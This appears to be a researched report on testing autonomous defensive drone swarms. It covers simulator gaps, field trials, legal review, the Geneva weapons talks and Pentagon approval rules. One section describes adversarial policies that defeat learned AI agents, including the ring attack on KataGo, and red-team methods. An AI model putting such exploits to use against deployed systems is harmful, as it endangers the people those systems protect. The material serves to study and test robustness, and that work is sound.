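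The evidence on whether test results hold in the field comes mainly from wheeled robots in a mock cloakroom and research quadcopters flown outdoors. The evidence on opponents who adapt comes from AI programs that play simulated sports and the board game Go. Two companies have demonstrated defensive swarms, but nearly all the public information about those trials comes from the companies themselves.

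### What simulators leave out

Of the things simulations leave out, radio problems are the best documented. Phillips and colleagues first tried their collision monitor in a simulator that delivered every message without loss or delay, so those tests could not reveal the lost and late messages that occurred in the outdoor flights. In the first set of those flights, two of the eight drones had worst-case delays about 50% longer than the others, although all eight had the same hardware and software. The researchers did not establish why, and a simulation of eight identical drones would not have shown the difference.

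Many laboratories also use cameras around the room to track each robot precisely, whereas a drone outdoors usually relies on GPS, which is less precise. If two drones' GPS positions are each off by 1.5 metres, the drones can be 3 metres closer together than they calculate. That hardly matters when they are 30 metres apart, but it could cause a collision when two interceptors converge on one intruder.

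Drones also disturb the air around them. A standard formula for a hovering rotor gives the speed of the air through it:

v = √(W/(2ρA))

W is the drone's weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area its propellers sweep. For a 2-kilogram quadcopter with four 25-centimetre propellers, v is about 6 metres a second. In theory, the air reaches twice that speed further down, before it mixes with the still air around it. A drone passing underneath could meet a downward wind of up to 13 metres a second, stronger than the 23 mph (10 metres a second) gusts in the earlier test example. If the simulator calculates the air around each drone separately, it leaves out the effect of this wind on the lower drone.

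Finally, simulated sensors may be more accurate than real ones. In the simpler of the two Bristol simulators, Abeywickrama and colleagues assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly. A real camera has to work in glare and rain, and in a swarm it also has many friendly drones in view. If a simulated drone always receives the correct label for every object, it will never mistake a partner for an intruder.

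### From simulation to open-air flight

Engineers usually start with cheap, simplified tests and move on to expensive, realistic ones. After a simple simulation, they may run the real flight software on a simulated aircraft. Phillips and colleagues packaged their program so that the same copy ran in simulation and on the drones.

The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing. The drone's actual computer runs its software on a bench, while a simulator sends it artificial sensor readings and calculates how the aircraft would respond to its commands. This can show whether the computer is fast enough. The collision monitor needed this check because its original Python code was too slow for the drones' small computers, a problem that a desktop simulation could easily have hidden.

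Test flights follow, often indoors first, then outdoors with a few drones before the whole swarm flies. Each step usually allows fewer runs than the last, so the most realistic tests provide the least data.

Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or dividing up their tasks. Only 8% (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% (about three) involved outdoor swarms of more than three aircraft. Most public claims about swarm methods therefore rest on simulated or indoor results. The survey covered five years of four academic conferences, so it does not measure private testing by armed forces and manufacturers.

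### One swarm tested at three levels

The Bristol cloakroom study is unusual because the researchers checked the same safety rule in a simple simulation, in a detailed one and on real robots. Five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers, small platforms that hold coats, and took them to a delivery area along one wall. Robots were not allowed in a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the fire exit, and at most one at a time was allowed in an amber zone, a strip 50 centimetres wide around the red one.

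In the simple simulation, carriers disappeared on delivery. The detailed simulation included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and carriers stayed where the robots delivered them. The researchers then copied the code from the detailed simulation directly onto the real robots. Cameras around the room tracked the robots, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not distort the results.

| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
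|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 200 seconds | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Average time with a robot in the red zone | about 14 seconds | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Average time with more than one robot in the amber zone | not given | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Limit on stationary robots | broken | not checked | not checked |
| Robots avoid obstacles more often than they work | yes | not checked | not checked |

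The swarm broke the fire exit rule at all three levels, so even the cheapest test, the simple simulation, detected the problem. But it understated how bad the problem was. If the rule had allowed a robot to be in the red zone for up to 30 seconds in each run, the swarm would have passed on average in the simple simulation and failed at the other two levels.

The exact times need some caution. The 14-second figure comes from a mathematical model the researchers built from averaged simulation data, so it is not quite the same measure as the other two. Five real runs are also very few for robots that wander at random. The cameras lost sight of robots underneath carriers, once for nearly 23 seconds, so they recorded positions only 79% to 90% of the time.

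Abeywickrama and colleagues attributed the differences partly to small inaccuracies that build up during a run, and partly to having programmed the robots differently at each level. More real runs might have reduced the differences, but the team considered the cost too high.

The livelock risk described earlier appeared in the simple simulation. The researchers did not check for it at the other levels, so nobody knows whether the real robots had it too.

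The team changed the design once during the study. In the first version of the simple simulation, a robot went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for another, with no state for delivery. The engineers checking the model pointed this out, and the designers added a delivery state. Without that state, nobody could have used the model to check a rule about what robots do while delivering. The team decided that designers and checkers would in future review the list of states together before anyone built a simulation.

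### What recent trials tested

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in September that it had demonstrated a defensive swarm called CARI at a US Army event for trying out prototypes. A radar detected a group of hostile drones, and a truck-mounted launcher released the defenders without a human command. The defenders flew together without colliding and formed a three-dimensional barrier in the attackers' path. When the attackers split up, the swarm recalculated the barrier and moved. One operator managed the whole swarm and had to switch it to a separate mode before its drones could lock on to individual attackers.

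The company reports that the drones achieved such a lock, but it doesn't report any interceptions. Antipov (2026) points this out in *Lockheed показала автономную ПВО из самоорганизующихся дронов*, an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab. The announcement also omits how many aircraft took part and how they would stop a target, so Antipov concludes that the demonstration does not confirm that the system would work in real use. His assessment is independent, but it relies on the company's account of the demonstration.

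Lockheed Martin says that the barrier "remained effective" after two drones temporarily lost contact, but this result is hard to judge without knowing how many drones were in the barrier. Losing two drones would be a much more severe test for a group of six than for a group of 60. No interceptions were reported, so "effective" may mean only that the barrier kept its shape. A drone that loses contact is also easier for its neighbours to handle than the half-failed drones described earlier.

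The announcement describes no friendly drones or civilian aircraft near the barrier, so it provides no evidence about false engagements. Lockheed Martin says any drone that meets basic requirements can join the swarm, but Antipov notes that the company has not shown this publicly with other manufacturers' drones. A mixed swarm would need new tests, if only because its drones would have different stopping distances.

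In a separate June test that used the same Sanctum family of counter-drone equipment, a missile brought down one attack drone, according to a Lockheed Martin press release (2026). This is evidence that the equipment's sensors can detect and track a target, but not that a swarm can divide several targets among its drones.

Fortem, an American company that also supplied CARI's radar, claims to have gone further. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that its drones captured five autonomous attackers, which Fortem believes was the first fully autonomous interception of five drones by five others. Even if the five captures were independent, they would not rule out a miss rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, since a system that misses 45% of the time would still capture all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

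The British Army's trial used eight drones but did not test defence. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, says the intended tasks include reconnaissance and surveillance. It reports that the army experimented with the swarm for eight weeks and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

One of those groups demonstrated eight quadcopters near Usk in Wales. Two scouts found mock-ups of armoured vehicles, an operator approved the attack, and another drone carried out a simulated strike, according to UNIAN, citing The Telegraph. The group had completed more than 200 real test flights and hundreds of simulations. These figures don't show how many failures occurred, so the 1.5% limit calculated earlier would apply only if every flight had been free of them. The group's lead company told Janes that simulation was key to speeding up the work. The mock-up vehicles did not dodge or fight back,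 so the strike shows little about how a swarm copes with an opponent.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held six large field experiments with swarms in its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017, according to its *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The experiments became steadily harder, and the last, at an army training site in Tennessee, used both flying and ground robots. OFFSET was meant to help small infantry units, so, like the British trial, it provides little evidence about interception.

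Other trials have tested defences against much larger attacks, but the defences were not swarms. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* describes an American test in June 2024 in which up to 50 drones of different types attacked at once from several directions. The eight defensive systems used radars, machine guns, missiles and jammers.

Combat experience cannot yet supply the evidence that tests lack. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but nobody has used them at meaningful scale in Ukraine. It describes current technology as one operator controlling several aircraft, which is less than a true swarm.

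### Why an opponent changes the failure rate

A swarm's overall failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs. The swarm in the earlier example failed on about 2.1% of all missions but on 20% of those in fog. An opponent who notices the difference and attacks only in fog raises the overall failure rate to 20%, even though the swarm hasn't changed and the testers' figure was correct for the original mix of situations.

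An opponent who adapts raises the failure rate more when the fault is rare. Suppose one situation in 1,000 always makes the swarm fail. If situations arise by chance, the swarm fails in about one mission in 1,000. An opponent trying situations at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find the fault, but could then use it every time until the owner noticed and fixed it. If 50 sites run the same software, they all have the fault.

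A failure rate measured in last year's storms may be a fair guide to this year's, but one measured against last year's attackers is less reliable because those who failed have a reason to try something else. Causing the swarm to bring down a friendly aircraft might also suit an opponent just as well as getting through, so testers need to look for false engagements that somebody could provoke as well as those that happen by accident.

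### AI players that lose to bad opponents

A learned policy may beat strong opponents and still lose to a weak one that behaves strangely. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots playing simple sports. In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past another that tries to block it. The runner had trained in a very large number of games against capable blockers.

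The researchers stopped the runner's training and then trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker won 86% of games by lying on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over by itself. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat this blocker almost every time but did worse against normal blockers. So the trick worked through what the runner saw, not through physical contact. It was much less effective in a sumo game between simpler, four-legged robots.

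The blocker played badly by any normal standard, so tests against better and better blockers might never have revealed the runner's weakness. Gavin and Bronz's interceptors had a more ordinary problem, because the evader that defeated them flew well.

The same approach worked against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opposing program against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Human experts could learn the method and win without a computer's help. The opposing program also won some games against other leading programs it had never played before.

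KataGo's record against normal opponents did not reveal this weakness. A tester who had watched it beat professionals in thousands of games would have put its chance of losing to an amateur-level opponent close to zero.

Later attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

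| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Alternate repeatedly between training an attacker and retraining the program | 81% |
| Train a new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the attacks the researchers already knew about, but none withstood an attacker that could train against the repaired version. Most successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Similarly, repairing a defensive swarm may remove only the version of a weakness that the testers found, even if the swarm then passes all its old tests.

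There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to drones. The attackers played huge numbers of games against an exact copy of the program, whereas each attempt against a real swarm uses up drones and may alert the swarm's owner. A swarm can also have hard limits that its learned policy cannot override. For example, if a runtime monitor keeps drones apart, an opponent who confuses the policy may still fail to make them collide.

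Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, yet one of the strongest Go programs had a serious weakness that ordinary play had not exposed. A swarm meets weather, decoys and objects that nobody has listed, so an opponent has more conditions to exploit. The opponent may not need a copy of the swarm's exact software, because the attack that exploited the Go program's weakness sometimes worked on other Go programs. Keeping the swarm's software secret and changing it often would make weaknesses harder to find, but each change also makes earlier tests less useful.

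### What a red team adds

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat a system before a real opponent does. Unlike a fuzzer, which varies inputs its designers have chosen, a red team can question which inputs to vary. They might study how the operators behave at the end of a shift, combine two small faults into a serious one, or notice that the swarm responds predictably to lost contact. They can also train an artificial opponent against a simulated copy of the swarm, as the Go researchers did. Engineers then have to confirm outside the simulator that the opponent's successful attacks work, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the swarm.

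Red teams can help estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, as well as list the ones they find. Suppose two teams work separately. One finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the weaknesses. Its 10 finds therefore suggest a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves roughly four undiscovered.

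This estimate, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently, and neither assumption is likely to hold. If both teams find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still overlooked the same cases, and two red teams with similar training might do the same.

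The time a red team needs to defeat a swarm also helps show whether the swarm is ready. If the team succeeds in two days, the swarm clearly isn't ready. If it fails after three months, the owner learns that a team with that skill, budget and access needs more than three months. An opponent at war may have years, and may capture a drone to study. Safety rules also prevent the red team from jamming radio near an airport or sending a real airliner through the buffer zone. So a red team can show that a swarm has weaknesses, but it can't prove that it has found them all.

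### When two swarms meet

A red team can practise against the swarm it has been given, but two swarms from different makers may meet for the first time in the air. Each reacts to the other, so neither maker's tests cover how the two interact.

When two swarms of 20 drones meet, each swarm contains 190 pairs of drones, and another 20 × 20 = 400 pairs have one drone from each side. Neither maker has tested those 400 pairs, which are more than half of the 780 total. In the work by Kolon and Schwartz mentioned earlier, colliding swarms flocked, circled or scattered, which suggests that the result can vary this much even when both swarms follow simple, known rules.

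If a defensive swarm moves its barrier to stay in front of the attackers, and the attackers are programmed to fly around any barrier, each turn to the left by the attackers moves the barrier left, and the attackers then turn further left. Both swarms could drift along the edge of the site until the defenders reach the limit of their area and stop. The attackers would then be free to continue over a nearby town, even though both programs had worked as written. CARI can reshape its barrier when attackers split up, which is a sensible response to a moving swarm, but a demonstration against one opposing swarm cannot show how CARI would react to others.

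Two defensive swarms could also provoke each other without either side ordering an attack. If rival states station swarms on both sides of a border, each swarm might send drones to inspect an approaching object and classify the other's inspection drones as intruders. The makers could not easily test for this because neither state would give the other its software.

Allies can test their swarms together, but even they have to plan for it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes work to make British, American and Australian swarms share information. A British swarm sends its intelligence to a British server, which passes it on to American and Australian servers. This is useful, but it is a smaller step than getting interceptors from three countries to agree within a second or two which of them will intercept which intruder, and which of the objects flying home are friendly.

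Without the other side's software, testers have to invent opposing swarms. They can vary how quickly the drones react, how closely they keep together and what they do when resisted, then look for combinations that make the defending swarm leave its area, lose its formation or attack the wrong object. If small changes to the invented swarm produce very different results, testers have reason to distrust the defending swarm against any opponent they have not tried.

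## What testing do the rules require before a defensive swarm is used?

No public rule sets a failure rate that a defensive swarm must meet before use. American policy requires realistic testing, more testing after changes and, for some swarms, approval by senior officials. International law requires many states to conduct a legal review but doesn't prescribe any tests. The decision therefore depends on how much evidence the responsible officials want. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has been pressing them to decide faster.

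The evidence comes from policy documents, diplomats' statements, news reports and some arithmetic. None of it shows how a real defensive swarm fared in these reviews.

### The Pentagon's directive

As far as the public record shows, the main American rule is still the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The White House memorandum that set a 90-day deadline for updating it came out in early June, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

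The DoD directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and "realistic" testing both during development and under operational conditions. Testers have to consider opponents who adapt and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The weapon should also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop and request instructions. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the same was true of the previous version.

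All this has to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS, points out that the earlier version of the directive used "ensure", a stronger requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a swarm will behave as intended. But DoD doesn't define "sufficient". After 200 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and officials might disagree about whether to accept that.

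Changes made after the first operational tests require further verification and testing. Engineers have to repeat earlier software tests to check that the safety features still work, and test any new operating state separately. These requirements cover changes that result from machine learning, so retraining a learned policy should lead to new tests. It is less clear whether adding ten drones of the same type requires new tests, because the code stays the same but the larger swarm may behave differently.

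The DoD gives testers more detailed guidance in a manual on operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) and a guidebook on testing during development (DoD, 2025). The guidebook's methods include runtime assurance, adversarial testing and certification for particular tasks. With that kind of certification, a swarm might qualify to guard a remote camp but not a base beside an airport.

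### Which swarms can skip senior review?

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) names the under secretary for policy among those who must approve development.

DoD exempts some operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment and defend locally against sudden or very large attacks. The exemption covers static defence of installations where people are present and onboard defence of crewed platforms, such as ships. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

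The directive has no separate category for swarms, so officials would have to fit each one to this wording:

| What the swarm defends | Would it be exempt? |
|---|---|
| A camp | Probably. The drones move, but the place they defend does not. |
| The ship that launches it | Probably. The interceptors leave the ship, but so do defensive missiles. |
| A convoy of crewed trucks | Unclear, if drones from one truck defend all the others. |
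| A foot patrol | Probably not, since a patrol is neither an installation nor a platform. |
| Uncrewed trucks on an operation | Probably, under the separate exemption. |

A swarm escorting empty trucks could skip a review that it would need before escorting soldiers on foot, which is slightly odd.

An exempt swarm must also remain under an operator's supervision. Designers may want the swarm to keep defending the camp after it loses contact with the ground, but the case for exempting it would then be weak because nobody could stop it.

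Systems exempt from senior review must still be tested. The deputy defence secretary can also waive senior review, but not legal review, when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

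Article 36 doesn't specify what tests a state should run. But the laws of war prohibit weapons that can't be directed at a military target or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires, and lawyers can't judge either point for a swarm without test results. They would need to know how often the swarm mistakes crewed aircraft for drones, where its wreckage falls, and what it does when it loses contact.

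Lawyers reviewing a swarm would need its results for each type of object and each environment, not just a single accuracy figure. Suppose a swarm classifies 99% of objects correctly, but most of its mistakes involve helicopters in fog. Lawyers who see only the 99% might approve it for general use. With the detailed results, they could forbid its use in fog when helicopters are flying. A swarm that passes legal review may still make mistakes, because a weapon can be lawful without being very reliable.

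Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. This sounds stricter than the American directive, which allows autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The practical difference may be small, since each government decides for itself what is appropriate and neither policy sets a maximum failure rate.

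### The text agreed in Geneva

On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, states meeting under the 128-party Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text could lead to treaty negotiations, but that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

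The July draft had required testing in realistic and variable environments. It had also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, called these requirements essential.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final text, along with references to design, development and ethics.

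Human Rights Watch does not list the testing clause among the deletions. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, said the text includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. He said these measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Understanding those effects would be difficult without tests, but neither account confirms that the text still requires testing in realistic and variable environments.

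The wording on human control also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised. It also said, according to another UN transcript, that states need not share source code or training data. On Türkiye's reading, an operator could set a defensive swarm's area and hours and then leave it to intercept on its own, and outside testers would have no right to inspect its software.

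In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It therefore probably covers a swarm that normally waits for approval but has a setting that lets it attack without approval. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a general class of targets from which the weapon selects. If an operator approves an attack on eight particular intruders, the swarm may fall outside the definition for that engagement, but not if the operator approves attacks on "hostile drones".

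In den Bosch called the agreement monumental, and Britain called it a significant milestone. Russia also welcomed it but maintained that autonomous weapons need no new restrictions. Austria said the result was well below its expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work.

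The next round of talks produced no binding rules either. In November, states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any state can block a treaty.

A future treaty might place few restrictions on defensive swarms. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. A swarm that intercepts only attack drones and missiles would probably meet both conditions. The ICRC reasons that such objects are unlikely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. That is true of a real missile, but the limit would not protect an aircraft that the swarm has mistaken for one.

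### Can a supervisor make up for missing tests?

The Pentagon may come to rely more on human supervisors. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

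How much a supervisor can check depends on the attack. Suppose the radar detects intruders 5 kilometres away and the software takes 5 seconds to classify them. The interceptors need 15 seconds to fly out, and they must stop the intruders at least 1 kilometre from the site.

| | One drone at 180 km/h | Twenty drones at 400 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the site | 100 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time to classify | −5 seconds | −5 seconds |
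| Interceptors' flight | −15 seconds | −15 seconds |
| Time to cross the last kilometre | −20 seconds | −9 seconds |
| Time left for the supervisor | 60 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time for each object | 60 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

With a minute for one object, the supervisor can look at the camera picture, check the list of expected flights and perhaps call the air traffic controller. In the mass attack, the supervisor would have time to look at only four of the twenty tracks, at four seconds each. If one of the twenty is a friendly drone and the supervisor picks tracks at random, the chance of looking at it is 20%. If interceptors can turn back in flight, the supervisor gains another 15 seconds and can look at seven tracks, which raises the chance to 35%.

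Software could flag the most doubtful tracks for the supervisor. That would help when the classifier has low confidence, but not when it misidentifies a track with high confidence, as Patriot did with the British Tornado.

Supervision works much better during quiet periods. In the earlier example of a month with few attacks, the classifier raised about 15 alarms, of which 10 were false. A supervisor who had time to examine every alarm and caught 90% of the false ones would reduce false engagements from 10 to 1. This depends on the supervisor staying more alert than the watch team at Tower 22, through weeks in which almost nothing happens.

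Some failures are also hard for a supervisor to correct. A veto can stop an interception, but it can't fill a gap in the defence or separate two drones that are about to collide.

To use the veto well, supervisors must know when to distrust the swarm, and they learn that mostly from tests. If nobody has tested the swarm in fog, its supervisor has no particular reason to doubt a classification made in fog. Testers therefore need to test the supervisor and the swarm together, for example by adding a friendly drone to a simulated raid of twenty and recording how often the supervisor stops the swarm from attacking it.

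### Field it now or test it first?

On 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. He reissued it in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Legal reviews should take about 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must grant interim or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

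The armed services also must not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not change the rules for operating these systems or authorise anyone to compromise safety, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

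The argument for speed is that lacking a defence can also kill people, as at Tower 22. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and neither account of the memo mentions a similar duty for one who approves it. Officials who are unsure may therefore find it easier to approve a request.

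Sharing test results between sites would save time, but results from a heavily attacked site are a poor guide to false alarms at a quiet one. Officials might not see a new site as a material change, because the system and its configuration would be the same, even though the change of site greatly affects the risk.

Learning in use works best for faults that are common and do little damage. If the swarm catches a friendly drone in a net, the owner can return the drone and correct the software. But a fault that occurs on one mission in 100,000 would take about 14 years on average to appear at one site that flies 20 missions a day. Fielding the swarm at 50 sites would cut the average wait to 100 days, but all 50 would have the fault in the meantime, and the owner might discover it only when an interceptor hit a crewed aircraft.

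People who want stricter testing disagree with the Pentagon about speed and about what counts as evidence. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* cautioned states against relying on "realistic simulations". The Bristol cloakroom study supports that caution, though some tests, such as those with airliners, are too dangerous to run except in simulation.

Independent testing also depends on staffing. The Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote the 2024 manual, is separate from the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Staffing in late 2026 may differ. With 46 people to oversee the testing of major weapons of every kind, the office can give each swarm only limited attention, particularly if the swarm's software changes every few weeks, though it can still do good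 work on a few programmes.
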